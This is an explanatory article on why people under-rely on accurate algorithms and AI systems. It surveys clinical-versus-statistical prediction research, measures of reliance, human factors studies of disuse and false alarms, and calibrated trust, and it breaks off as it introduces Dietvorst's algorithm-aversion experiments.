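# Under-reliance on reliable AI: why people do not delegate to systems they have reason to trust

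## What under-reliance is and when it is a mistake

Under-reliance means relying on an automated system less than would serve one's goals, given the evidence one has about it. A loan officer who keeps overruling a scoring formula with a better record than hers, and loses money as a result, under-relies on the formula. Over-reliance means relying on a system more than would serve one's goals, given the same evidence. Both terms are judgements about a choice, so before calling a refusal a mistake, one has to know what the person wanted, what she knew, and how well she would have decided without help.

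Research on the subject began in clinical psychology. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared two ways of predicting what people will do. An expert can weigh the facts of a case in his head, or a formula can combine them by a fixed rule. About 20 such comparisons existed, and by the account of Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the formula equalled or beat the expert in every one. (Meehl had at first scored one study for the experts; a later correction made it a draw.)

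By the 1990s, 136 studies had compared expert judgement with formulas, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole and bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl (1996) counted 64 that favoured the formula by a practically meaningful margin (roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct), 64 near-ties, and 8 that favoured the expert. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Most professionals kept relying on their own judgement. This was not under-reliance for those who had no formula for the decision they faced, but the rest had one available and did not use it.

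The resistance looks less uniform today than it did to Meehl. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments mostly from 2020 onwards, describes people who under-use good systems in some settings and over-rely on poor ones in others. Telling people how good a system is does not always make them delegate more. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to an AI from a pool of ten. Full disclosure about the AIs led to more delegation than no disclosure only when the pool held a high share of poor ones. Even when participants could identify an AI with certainty as 90% accurate, they delegated only 57.7% of decisions to it. Whether that is too little depends on the definitions and arithmetic below.

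### Terms

Reliance is behaviour. A woman who drives to work with a navigation app relies on it when its route determines or changes the one she drives. If she glances at the screen and then drives the way she would have gone anyway, she has not relied on the app, however highly she thinks of it.

Trust is her belief or attitude that the app will do what she needs, which here is to find a fast route. Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. She may be sure that the app is excellent and still choose her own roads because she enjoys it, or she may doubt the app but follow it in a strange city because she has nothing better. Irlenbusch uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control, a natural choice for an economist, who observes what people do. But this usage makes it hard to describe someone who thinks highly of the app and never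 uses it, which is the case of interest here.

Delegation is one kind of reliance. The driver delegates when she hands over the whole decision and follows the app turn by turn. She takes advice when she compares the proposed route with her own plan and then decides. Taking advice lets her catch a bad suggestion, but it also lets her reject a good one. People who refuse to delegate may still be willing to take advice, so applying a result about one to the other requires further evidence.

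Suppose now that the driver wants to arrive as early as possible and knows that the app's routes have been quicker than hers for months. If she still picks her own route, she is under-relying on the app. Following it into a street she can see is under water would be over-reliance. Whether ignoring the app is a mistake depends on her goals and her evidence. If she takes the lake road for the view, she is happy to lose the ten minutes, so she is not making a mistake. Someone who installed the app yesterday and has heard nothing about it may lose time by ignoring it, but she has not yet made a mistake in this sense.

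A few terms overlap with under-reliance but differ in meaning. Engineers and psychologists who study how people work with machines use "disuse" to mean neglecting or switching off automation that would help. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, popularised the term "algorithm aversion", which broadly means preferring a human judge, including oneself, to an algorithm that performs at least as well. In a narrower sense, it means losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same error. "Algorithm appreciation" is the opposite tendency, giving advice more weight when told that it came from an algorithm than when told that it came from a person. Aversion in the broad sense will usually produce under-reliance. But a driver who would refuse a human navigator's directions as often as an app's can under-rely on the app without objecting to machines,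 and her delegation rate alone cannot distinguish her from someone who does object.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the delegation rate, the share of decisions that people hand over, but its meaning depends on the study's design. Dietvorst and his co-authors let participants choose once between their own forecasts and a statistical model's, and that choice determined their bonuses for all ten rounds. A rate of 60% there means that 60% of people chose the model. When participants choose afresh for each decision, 60% might mean that everyone delegates about 60% of the time, or that six people in ten always delegate and the others never do. These two patterns probably have different causes.

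For advice, researchers often count how frequently people switch to the recommended answer when it differs from their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a reliance level this way, as the probability that the final decision follows the AI, given that the AI and the person recommended different things. Cases where they agree are left out because the advice changes nothing in them. Suppose that over 100 mornings the driver's plan matches the app's route 70 times, and that on the other 30 she follows the app 12 times. She drives the app's route on 82 mornings, which sounds like heavy reliance, but her reliance level is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

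Calculating this measure requires the person's own answer from before they saw the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues point out that without some safeguard, people may anchor on the AI's answer and never form their own, or submit their own without looking at the AI's. In either case, the measure no longer reflects a choice between two recommendations.

Numerical estimates call for a graded measure, because people can move part of the way. The usual one is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

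weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the driver expects a trip of 40 minutes, the app gives 60, and she then plans for 45, the weight is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it falls outside 0 to 1 when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, so each study needs a rule for these cases.

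A person can give advice a weight below 1 without under-relying on it. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's own error and a is that of the adviser's. When the two are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. When the app's typical error is half the driver's, the best weight is 0.8, so her 0.25 is far too low. When the app's typical error is twice hers, the best weight is 0.2, so her 0.25 is slightly too high. None of the three measures is therefore enough to identify a mistake without a benchmark for comparison.

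### When delegation pays

For a decision that is simply right or wrong the benchmark takes a few lines. Let a right decision bring a gain G and a wrong one a loss L, and let c be the cost of using the system: a fee, say, or the time it takes. Write p for the person's own chance of being right and q for the system's. Deciding alone is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

on average, and delegating is worth

qG − (1 − q)L − c.

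Subtract the first expression from the second and what remains is (q − p)(G + L) − c. Delegation therefore pays when

q − p > c / (G + L).

For delegation to be worthwhile, the system's accuracy must exceed one's own by more than the cost of using it divided by the stake, which is the difference in value between being right and being wrong.

If a correct decision gains $1, a wrong one loses $1, and using the system costs 10 cents, the required margin in accuracy is 0.10 / 2, or five percentage points. A person who is right 60% of the time should therefore delegate to any system that is right more than 65% of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time yields 70 cents per decision after its cost, compared with 20 cents for deciding alone. The required margin shrinks as the stake grows, and when the system costs nothing, the more accurate party should decide.

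Relying on a formula can also save money. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost the taxpayer at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Because the formula is cheaper, he and Grove think it fair to count near-ties in accuracy in their tally as wins for the formula.

In this simple setting, caution is a reason to use the system, so it does not explain a refusal. Leaving the cost aside, both options are gambles on the same two outcomes, being right and being wrong, and the more accurate decider gives a better chance of being right. Anyone who would rather be right than wrong should prefer that decider, whatever her taste for risk. Grove and Meehl answer the objection that averages do not apply to a single decision with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver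 with one live round and a revolver with five. No sane person in his place would be indifferent. Caution can help explain a refusal when the system's accuracy is uncertain, which is one reason why experiments that disclose it in full are so instructive.

The rule assumes that the stakes are the same whoever decides and that all kinds of error are equally bad. If a system is right more often but misses the dangerous cases, the comparison needs a separate loss for each type of error. The rule also compares two averages, which can hide a lot of variation between cases.

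### The broken leg

Meehl described this difficulty in 1954 with what became the standard example. A sociologist has a formula that puts the chance of Professor X going to the cinema on Friday night at 0.84. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula may be excellent, but the sociologist should no longer rely on the 0.84, because the formula's inputs do not include the broken leg, which decides whether Professor X goes. The sociologist has private information, meaning relevant facts about a case that the person has and the system lacks.

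A person who knows something an AI does not can be right to keep some decisions, even if the AI is much more accurate overall. Imagine 100 cases, of which the AI would get 90 right and the person 60. In 15 of these cases, the person has information the AI lacks, and she is right 98% of the time while the AI is right 70% of the time. She can expect to get 14.7 of those 15 right, compared with 10.5 for the AI. On the other 85, the AI gets 79.5 right, or about 94%, and she gets 45.3, or about 53%.

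If she delegates everything, 90 cases are decided correctly. If she keeps the 15 cases on which she has private information and delegates the other 85, the total rises to about 94 (79.5 from the AI and 14.7 from her), so full delegation was a slight over-reliance. If she instead keeps 15 ordinary cases, she gets about 8 of them right where the AI would have got 14, and the AI still makes its errors on the cases she should have kept. The total drops to about 84. Her delegation rate is 85% whichever 15 she keeps, so the rate alone does not show whether she did four cases better than the AI or six worse.

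This gives a reasonable defence to anyone who doesn't delegate everything, and professionals have often used it. Grove and Meehl accept the logic but dispute the facts. Their argument starts with yes-or-no predictions. When the expert and the formula agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their overall records must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would have the better record overall. In the studies, experts do not have the better record, so on balance their overrides must be wrong.

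In the 100 cases, suppose every decision is yes-or-no and the person and the AI disagree on 40 of them. Since the AI finishes 30 ahead, it must be right in 35 of the disagreements and she in 5. At least four of her five come from the cases on which she has private information. Broken-leg cases do occur, then, but a person who overrules the AI whenever she disagrees with it will still score only 60, because her 5 good overrides are outnumbered by 35 bad ones. Grove and Meehl describe this possibility. They suspect that many disagreements have nothing to do with a special fact, and that the expert is weighing the same facts as the formula, but less well and less consistently. They warn that talking experts out of every override might even lower the success rate, if it removed the few good ones and left the careless weighting in place. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two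 kinds of disagreement. Researchers have since measured overrides in several professions, and the results differ by setting.

Having extra information also helps experts less than one might expect. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had everything that went into the formula and more. One of the oldest, by Sarbin in 1943, compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude score and a high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, further test results, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. They matched the equation for women and did worse than it for men. A broken leg differs from an eight-page form in two ways that Grove and Meehl describe. Anyone can verify a broken leg by looking, and everyone agrees on what follows from it, whereas neither is true of an impression that an applicant "seems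 driven".

In the example, each case a person keeps because she has private information (a "broken leg") adds 0.28 of a correct decision on average. Each ordinary case she keeps because she mistakes it for a broken leg loses about 0.40, and this loss grows with the system's lead on ordinary cases. If she keeps 15 cases, at least 9 must be genuine broken legs for her to do better than by delegating everything. These figures illustrate why Grove and Meehl advise experts to set a high threshold for overruling a formula.

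### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

A person can thus lose in two ways, by keeping the wrong number of decisions or by keeping the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues used this distinction to develop a way of measuring reliance. They objected to a common definition, under which reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, because nobody knows whether the advice is correct when deciding whether to accept it. Under that definition, someone who hands all 100 cases to the AI would be over-relying in the ten cases it gets wrong and never under-relying, even though she gets 30 more cases right than she could have alone.

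Their alternative compares people with an imaginary decision-maker who knows, from the information available in each case, how likely the person and the AI are to be right, and follows whichever is more likely to be right. This decision-maker's score is the benchmark, and the score from always following whichever is more accurate overall is the baseline. In the example, the benchmark is 94.2 and the baseline is 90, so combining the person and the AI can add at most 4.2 correct decisions.

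Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to rely on the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but could still choose the best cases for it. The benchmark minus this constrained score is the reliance loss, which comes from relying on the AI at the wrong overall rate. The constrained score minus the real person's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell apart the cases where the AI is more likely to be right and those where the person is. They divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline to make results from different tasks comparable. They count reliance only in cases where the person and the AI disagree, but the same reasoning applies to delegation across all cases. The method gives the following results for the 100 cases, in numbers of correct decisions and without the division.

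| What the person does | Delegation rate | Correct | Lost through the wrong rate | Lost through the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 15 cases with private information | 85% | 94.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps 15 ordinary cases | 85% | 84.0 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Keeps the 15 with private information and 25 ordinary ones | 60% | 84.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Keeps 40 cases at random | 60% | 78.0 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Delegates everything | 100% | 90.0 | 4.2 | 0 |

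Two of the people in the table end up with 84 correct decisions for different reasons. The first delegates as often as she should but chooses poorly which cases to delegate. The second keeps every case on which she has an advantage, but also keeps 25 that she should have delegated. Telling them both that the AI is 90% accurate might help the second. It would do little for the first, who already delegates at the right rate and needs to learn where the AI is weak.

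Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments on AI advice. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI whose accuracy the experimenters had set close to the participants' own. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. But participants fell short of the ideal almost entirely because they followed the AI on the wrong questions, rather than because they followed it too often. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was much better at this than they were. The ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing by consulting the humans, and under nearly every form of assistance people would have scored higher if they had always followed the AI.

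The reported discrimination losses may be too large. When almost every case is unique, as with reviews and law-school questions, researchers cannot tell from the data how often the AI would succeed on cases just like a given one. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight, which makes everyone else look undiscriminating by comparison. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and report that their conclusions held.

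For under-delegation, the contrast between the two tasks matters more than either result alone. A low delegation rate might be sensible when the person has something to add, as with the law-school questions. When the person and the system look at the same material and the system reads it far better, as with the hotel reviews, the person will rarely know anything that justifies overruling it, and keeping decisions for herself is likely to make her less accurate.

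### What counts as a reason to trust

The benchmark needs two probabilities, and people seldom know either exactly. Under-reliance is a mistake when a person has reason to trust the system. She has that reason when the system has a track record on the same kind of case, she knows the record, and the record is credible. Irlenbusch includes the same requirement when he defines under-reliance as the rejection of useful AI despite credible evidence of performance.

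"The same kind of case" is the hardest part to pin down, since every case belongs to many kinds. A system that is right 90% of the time over all patients may also be right only 70% of the time with patients over eighty. Grove and Meehl compare this to the problem of a life insurer, who could always divide his customers into smaller groups but would soon have too few people in each. They still criticize clinicians who dismiss a formula because researchers tested it elsewhere. If it beat the local experts by 20% in several other clinics and loses 10% of its accuracy in a new one, it is still ahead. A clinician who claims that his own patients are radically different bears the burden of proof, and he can check by having a clerk tally the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases in the ordinary course of work.

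Seeing a system do well a few times is not enough to know how accurate it is. If it gets nine answers out of ten right, a standard calculation puts its true accuracy anywhere between about 60% and 98%, so a person who is right 60% of the time herself could reasonably hesitate to rely on it. After 90 correct answers out of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%, and she no longer has this reason to hesitate. Participants in an experiment don't need to see that many answers if the experimenter tells them the true accuracy and they believe it.

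A performance figure is less credible when it comes from a seller, who stands to gain from a good result and chose the test cases, than when it comes from an outside test. Irlenbusch adds, following Jacovi and colleagues (2021), that trust is warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Someone who relies on a chatbot because it writes fluently may get good answers, but her trust is unwarranted because she would have relied just as much on a bad chatbot that wrote as fluently.

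Applying the benchmark requires the same kind of evidence about the person as about the system. A driver who wrongly believes that she picks the fastest route 95 times out of 100 is being consistent when she ignores an app that does so 90 times, but she is mistaken about her own accuracy. Grove and Meehl argue that if one or two clinicians in a hundred outperform the formula, no clinician may assume he is one of them without a record of his own predictions. Most of the clinicians they had in mind kept no such record, though they demanded one for the formula.

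### Refusal for other reasons

People sometimes decline to use a system they know would decide better, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Irlenbusch warns against treating every such refusal as irrational aversion, since it may express a principled concern for agency or dignity. A driver may not want a company to record where she goes. A judge may hold that a defendant is owed reasons from someone who can answer for them, even if a score would be more accurate. Neither is under-relying on the system, because both are pursuing goals that accuracy does not measure.

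Some of these reasons fit into the benchmark as part of the cost c. A driver who fears that her insurer will buy her location data faces an expected loss, which she can weigh against the minutes saved. A driver who thinks her movements are nobody else's business, whatever the consequences, is not weighing losses against benefits, and including her objection in c would misrepresent it. Accountability is even more awkward, because a doctor who ignores a good diagnostic program for fear of being blamed for its errors may be serving her own interests. If so, she makes no mistake by the definition used here, even though her patients bear the loss. The fault lies with whatever rule punishes her more for an error made with the program than for one made without it.

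Grove and Meehl would disagree with part of this. They answer the complaint that statistical prediction treats patients as objects by arguing that a physician who prescribes penicillin because it works better on average need not be cold towards the patient. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks accuracy and kindness are incompatible, but it does not address the judge's objection to handing over the decision, which would remain however courteously the score was presented.

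The concept of under-reliance would be empty, however, if any refusal to delegate could be excused by supposing that the person values something else enough. The benchmark at least shows how much she would have to value it. If the person is right 60% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and each answer wins or loses a dollar, keeping the decision gives up 60 cents on average. Someone who does so knowingly must value deciding for herself, or whatever else she is protecting, at more than 60 cents each time. That is plausible for a medical choice about her own body, but much less so for the twentieth round of a laboratory guessing task, where no privacy is at stake and nobody else bears the result. Experimenters can also test this excuse. If the value she places on deciding is fixed, it should matter less as the stakes rise, so she should be more willing to delegate when more money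 depends on the answer. And a person with a considered reason to refuse should still refuse after seeing both her own accuracy and the system's.

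## Trust, self-confidence and the disuse of automated aids

A clinician who distrusts a formula can choose not to use it, but pilots, train crews and plant operators work beside machines that are already running, which they must switch off, muffle or learn to ignore. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began to ask why operators did this to equipment that worked.

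### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, as when a pilot stops checking what the autopilot is doing. "Disuse" is neglecting or under-using automation. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must run the system. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, because an operator left with only the tasks the machine doesn't do may come to rely on it too much or too little.

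Disuse defined this way need not be a mistake. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, narrowed the term to failures to rely on an aid when relying on it would maximise gains or minimise losses. This is nearly the same as under-reliance, except that it depends on whether relying on the aid would in fact have been better, regardless of whether the operator had any evidence of that.

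A railway accident shows what disuse can look like. On 4 January 1987 three coupled Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and onto the track of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at over 120 mph. The collision killed 16 people. Investigators found tape over the opening of a warning whistle in the leading freight cab, according to an Associated Press story in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987). The whistle essentially duplicated the signal lights inside the cab, and some engineers said crews muffled it because it annoyed them. The freight train's engineer denied taping it.

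The cab signals should have turned restrictive 4,450 feet before the stop signal. The train would cover that distance in about 47 seconds at 64 mph, its speed when the engineer braked. In *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the whistle, which had been muted with tape, among the contributing factors. It gave the probable cause as the engineer's impairment from marijuana, together with the lack of automatic backup devices on all trains using the line. Nobody can know how the impaired engineer would have responded to a working whistle.

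Most disuse does less visible damage. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites paper mills in the 1980s where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of installing them. Such cases show that disuse happens, but to find out why, researchers needed a plant where they could introduce faults deliberately.

### Trust minus self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Participants had to heat the juice enough to make it safe without spoiling it. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch between the two freely. They worked for two hours a day over three days. From time to time the experimenters made one subsystem fail, whether it was under manual or automatic control. Participants also rated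 their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant manually.

Operators' trust ratings fell after a fault and recovered gradually as the plant went on working. In Lee and Moray's 1992 model of these ratings, present trust depended on earlier trust as well as on the plant's recent performance and faults. An operator therefore kept some trust after a pump failed, but needed more than one good run to regain the rest.

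Trust alone did not explain who used the automatic controllers. Lee (1992) examined how trust and self-confidence related to the choice of control in his dissertation from this project, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and he and Moray published a paper under the same title in 1994. In general, operators used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use, depending on the controller.

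A small calculation shows how such a rule behaves. Let T be trust and S self-confidence, both on a scale from 1 to 10, and let b be a personal leaning towards manual control. A simple version of the rule, with an invented slope, is

probability of automatic control = 1 / (1 + e^−(T − S − b)).

An operator with a trust of 7, a self-confidence of 5 and no leaning either way chooses automatic control with a probability of 0.88. If a fault cuts her trust to 4, the probability drops to 0.27. A colleague with a trust of 8 and a self-confidence of 9 also has a probability of 0.27, although he trusts the automation more than she did before the fault. If she had a leaning of 2 points towards manual control, her probability before the fault would have been 0.5.

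The rule has the same form as the benchmark for delegation, but it replaces the two true accuracies with the operator's beliefs about them, and the cost with her leaning. An operator may therefore judge a machine correctly and still under-rely on it because she overrates herself, as people often do. Praising the machine to her would not correct that error.

The plant data support the rule less firmly than the percentages suggest. The same people supplied the ratings and made the choices, and someone who has run a pump by hand all morning may report high self-confidence partly because she has been running it herself. Participants' choices also changed less than their feelings did. By Dzindolet and colleagues' account, some participants were prone to manual control and others to automatic, and they seldom switched a subsystem between the two during a session, even after a failure. This habit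 can sustain itself, since a person who never switches a controller on doesn't see how well it would have done.

### When people know the aid is better

If disuse comes from misjudging the machine or oneself, then showing people how many errors each has made should cure it. Mary Dzindolet and her co-workers tested this with students in Oklahoma, in experiments first reported in 1999. Participants looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, each for three-quarters of a second. About half the slides showed a soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. Participants said whether a soldier was there and how sure they were. They then saw the verdict of a "contrast detector", which they understood to be a computer program that scanned the picture for signs of a person.

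At the end, some participants learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Every participant then chose whether to be paid for her own decisions or for the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Moes and others (1999), in which 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

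The money at stake was small. If a participant had been wrong on 20% of the slides and the detector on 10%, choosing the detector would have given her one more correct decision in ten, worth 50 cents. Many students might knowingly give up 50 cents to be paid for their own work, which would not be under-reliance. But the participants' written reasons suggest that this does not fully explain their choices. In one experiment, 23% justified their choice by saying that they did not trust the aid as much as they trusted themselves, which is a claim about accuracy.

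The design comes close to full disclosure, and goes further in one way by also telling participants their own record. In the 2026 experiment with a pool of AIs, people delegated only 57.7% of decisions to an AI that they could identify with certainty as 90% accurate. That figure is not directly comparable with Dzindolet's 81%, because hers is a share of people who each chose once and the 57.7% is a share of decisions. Her participants had also just watched the detector judge 200 slides. Some of them must have seen it miss a soldier they could plainly see, and people may lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after such an error. Her result therefore shows that disclosure can fail in people who have watched a system err, but it doesn't show how they would have acted on the error counts alone.

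In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish three possible explanations. In a recognition error, the operator does not notice that she can choose between manual and automatic control. In an appraisal error, she misjudges how well one or the other would do. In an action error, she knowingly picks the option with the lower expected outcome. The coupon offer rules out recognition errors, and the error counts should have corrected most misjudgements in anyone who believed them, so some of the 81% may have knowingly chosen the worse option. The participants who still said that they trusted the aid less had apparently kept a wrong appraisal despite the figures, or thought the figures irrelevant.

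In another experiment with the same slides, participants saw the detector's verdict before giving their own and had as long as they liked to decide. They erred on 27% of the slides that the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues read as more misuse than disuse, the reverse of the earlier result. The pattern held whether participants knew the detector to be 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The researchers attribute the reversal to participants seeing the verdict first, which can replace a person's own search. But the decision was also different, because participants could accept or reject the advice on each slide, whereas choosing the detector in the coupon offer meant giving up their own answers altogether. The experiments do not separate the two explanations, and under either one, the same person could follow a machine slide by slide yet refuse to be paid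 by its results.

In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three larger experiments, with nearly 275 students, and again found a bias towards relying on oneself. Participants rated automated aids above human ones, yet were more likely to underuse the automated ones. The researchers suggested that people expect a machine to be perfect and so take its errors as a sign that it is faulty.

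If that is right, telling people why an aid makes errors should help them keep relying on it. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this in three further studies with the soldier slides, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students considered the detector trustworthy at first but came to distrust even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. Those who were told why it might err, for instance because the shading of a tree can resemble a human form, trusted and relied on it more. However, the explanation raised trust and reliance even when the detector did not deserve them, so it did not make people better judges of the aid.

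### Alarms that are usually wrong

Parasuraman and Riley thought false alarms were a simpler and common cause of disuse in the workplace. They traced many of these alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is.

Imagine a collision alarm in a car that assesses 100,000 traffic situations, of which 100 are dangerous. It sounds in 99% of the dangerous situations and, mistakenly, in 5% of the safe ones. The driver hears 99 true alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900). The chance that any given alarm is true is 99 / (99 + 4,995), or about 1.9%. In general, if b is now the base rate of the hazard, h the share of hazards that set off the alarm and f the share of safe situations that do,

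chance that an alarm is true = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

Many of the alarm's warnings are false mainly because the hazard is rare. If half of all situations were dangerous, the same alarm would be right about 95% of the times it sounded.

A designer can raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds. If it then sounded in 90% of the dangerous situations and 1% of the safe ones, it would give 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. About 8% of alarms would be true, but the alarm would miss ten hazards instead of one. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined this problem in cars, where practical limits make perfect detection difficult. The right threshold depends on the driver as well as the sensor. Sorkin and Woods (1985), cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, found that the setting at which an aid performs best alone is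 not the one at which the aid and its operator perform best together.

When the original alarm is silent, only one situation in 94,906 is dangerous, so a driver who takes silence to mean safety will almost never be wrong. Researchers who study alarms call acting on a warning "compliance" and acting on its absence "reliance", which is a narrower sense of "reliance" than the one used here. A driver might reasonably ignore the warning and still be reassured when there is none. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed hazards should reduce reliance in this narrower sense.

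Whether she should ignore the alarm depends on the effort and risk of responding. She should respond when the chance that the alarm is true, multiplied by the harm a response could prevent, exceeds that effort and risk. At 1.9%, the harm has to be more than about 51 times as great. Glancing at the road takes almost no effort compared with the harm of a crash, so she should look up every time, even though the alarm will nearly always be false. Emergency braking can itself cause a crash, so she would be right not to brake on the alarm alone. Operators who learn to respond slowly, or to check something else first, may be responding sensibly to an unreliable alarm.

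Disabling the alarm is harder to defend, because silence is then no longer evidence of safety. In the example, silence from a working alarm lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 95,000. If the alarm is disabled, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. Crews who muffled the whistle on Conrail locomotives with tape could reply that it only repeated the signal lights, and the complaint in the newspaper account was about annoyance, with no mention of false alarms. The whistle adds little while a crew watches the lights. It is useful when nobody is watching, but crews find it hard to keep those occasions in mind when deciding whether to put up with the noise.

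Distrust of one alarm may also spread to others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) considers an air traffic control system whose alert for aircraft on conflicting paths is often false and sounds the same as the alerts for other dangers. Controllers might then come to disregard them all. However, Bliss and others (1995), cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, found that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the "cry wolf" effect, people's tendency to ignore alarms after false ones. The Fort Sill students responded much less to reliability figures. This may be because operators who learn to take an alarm seriously still decide what to do about it, whereas the students had to give up their own answers.

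### Calibrated trust

In 2004 Lee and See organized two decades of this work around the idea that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the automation can do. Trusting a machine beyond its capabilities leads to misuse, while trusting it too little leads to disuse. More trust is therefore an improvement only for people who have too little, so making students rely on poor detectors was a flaw in the explanation they were given.

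Matching trust to capability on average is not enough. Lee and See also ask how much trust changes when capability changes, which they call resolution. An operator's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a detector that is right 90% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 60% of the time. Their other measure, specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and occasions rather than to the machine as a whole. A driver with specific trust might rely on her navigation app on motorways but doubt it on farm tracks. This would help her decide which cases to hand over, as well as how many.

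Operators need different kinds of information to form such trust. Lee and See distinguish the machine's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). An error count is information about performance, while the remark about trees and human forms is about process. The students could in principle have used that remark to judge which slides to be wary of, since the aid would be safer to trust on open ground than in a wood. But the 2003 studies recorded a general rise in trust and reliance.

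Researchers have also used the pasteurisation plant simulation to study where trust comes from. Muir and Moray (1996) concluded from experiments with a similar simulation that an operator's trust rests at first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates, again introducing errors into the plant, and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. This gives mild support to the hope that people will trust a machine for its record, but the finding concerns trust ratings, and in Lee and See's account trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

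In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) gave people a decision aid that was 93% reliable and compared their performance with that of a statistically ideal user, who would combine her own evidence with the aid's and give each its proper weight. The participants fell well short of this ideal. Some of the shortfall could come from weighing the aid's advice badly from one case to the next, which people may do even when their opinion of the aid is accurate.

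## Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err

The students who refused to have their cafeteria coupons depend on a contrast detector's performance had first seen its judgments of about 200 slides, including its mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey suspected that this kind of experience turns people against algorithms. They observed that a driver whose own detour makes her 20 minutes late will usually shrug it off, but if her navigation device had chosen the detour, she might stop using the device. Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err is algorithm aversion in the narrow sense. Dietvorst and colleagues looked for it in five experiments, published in 2015, that a lot of later research builds on.

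### The five experiments

In three of the experiments, people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts from a real past student's application, such as test scores and the quality of the essay, and forecast the student's percentile rank among classmates for later success. In the other two, run online, people used five facts about an American state, such as its population rank and its number of major airports, to forecast its rank from 1 to 50 in departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts, so participants had no private information to justify overruling it.

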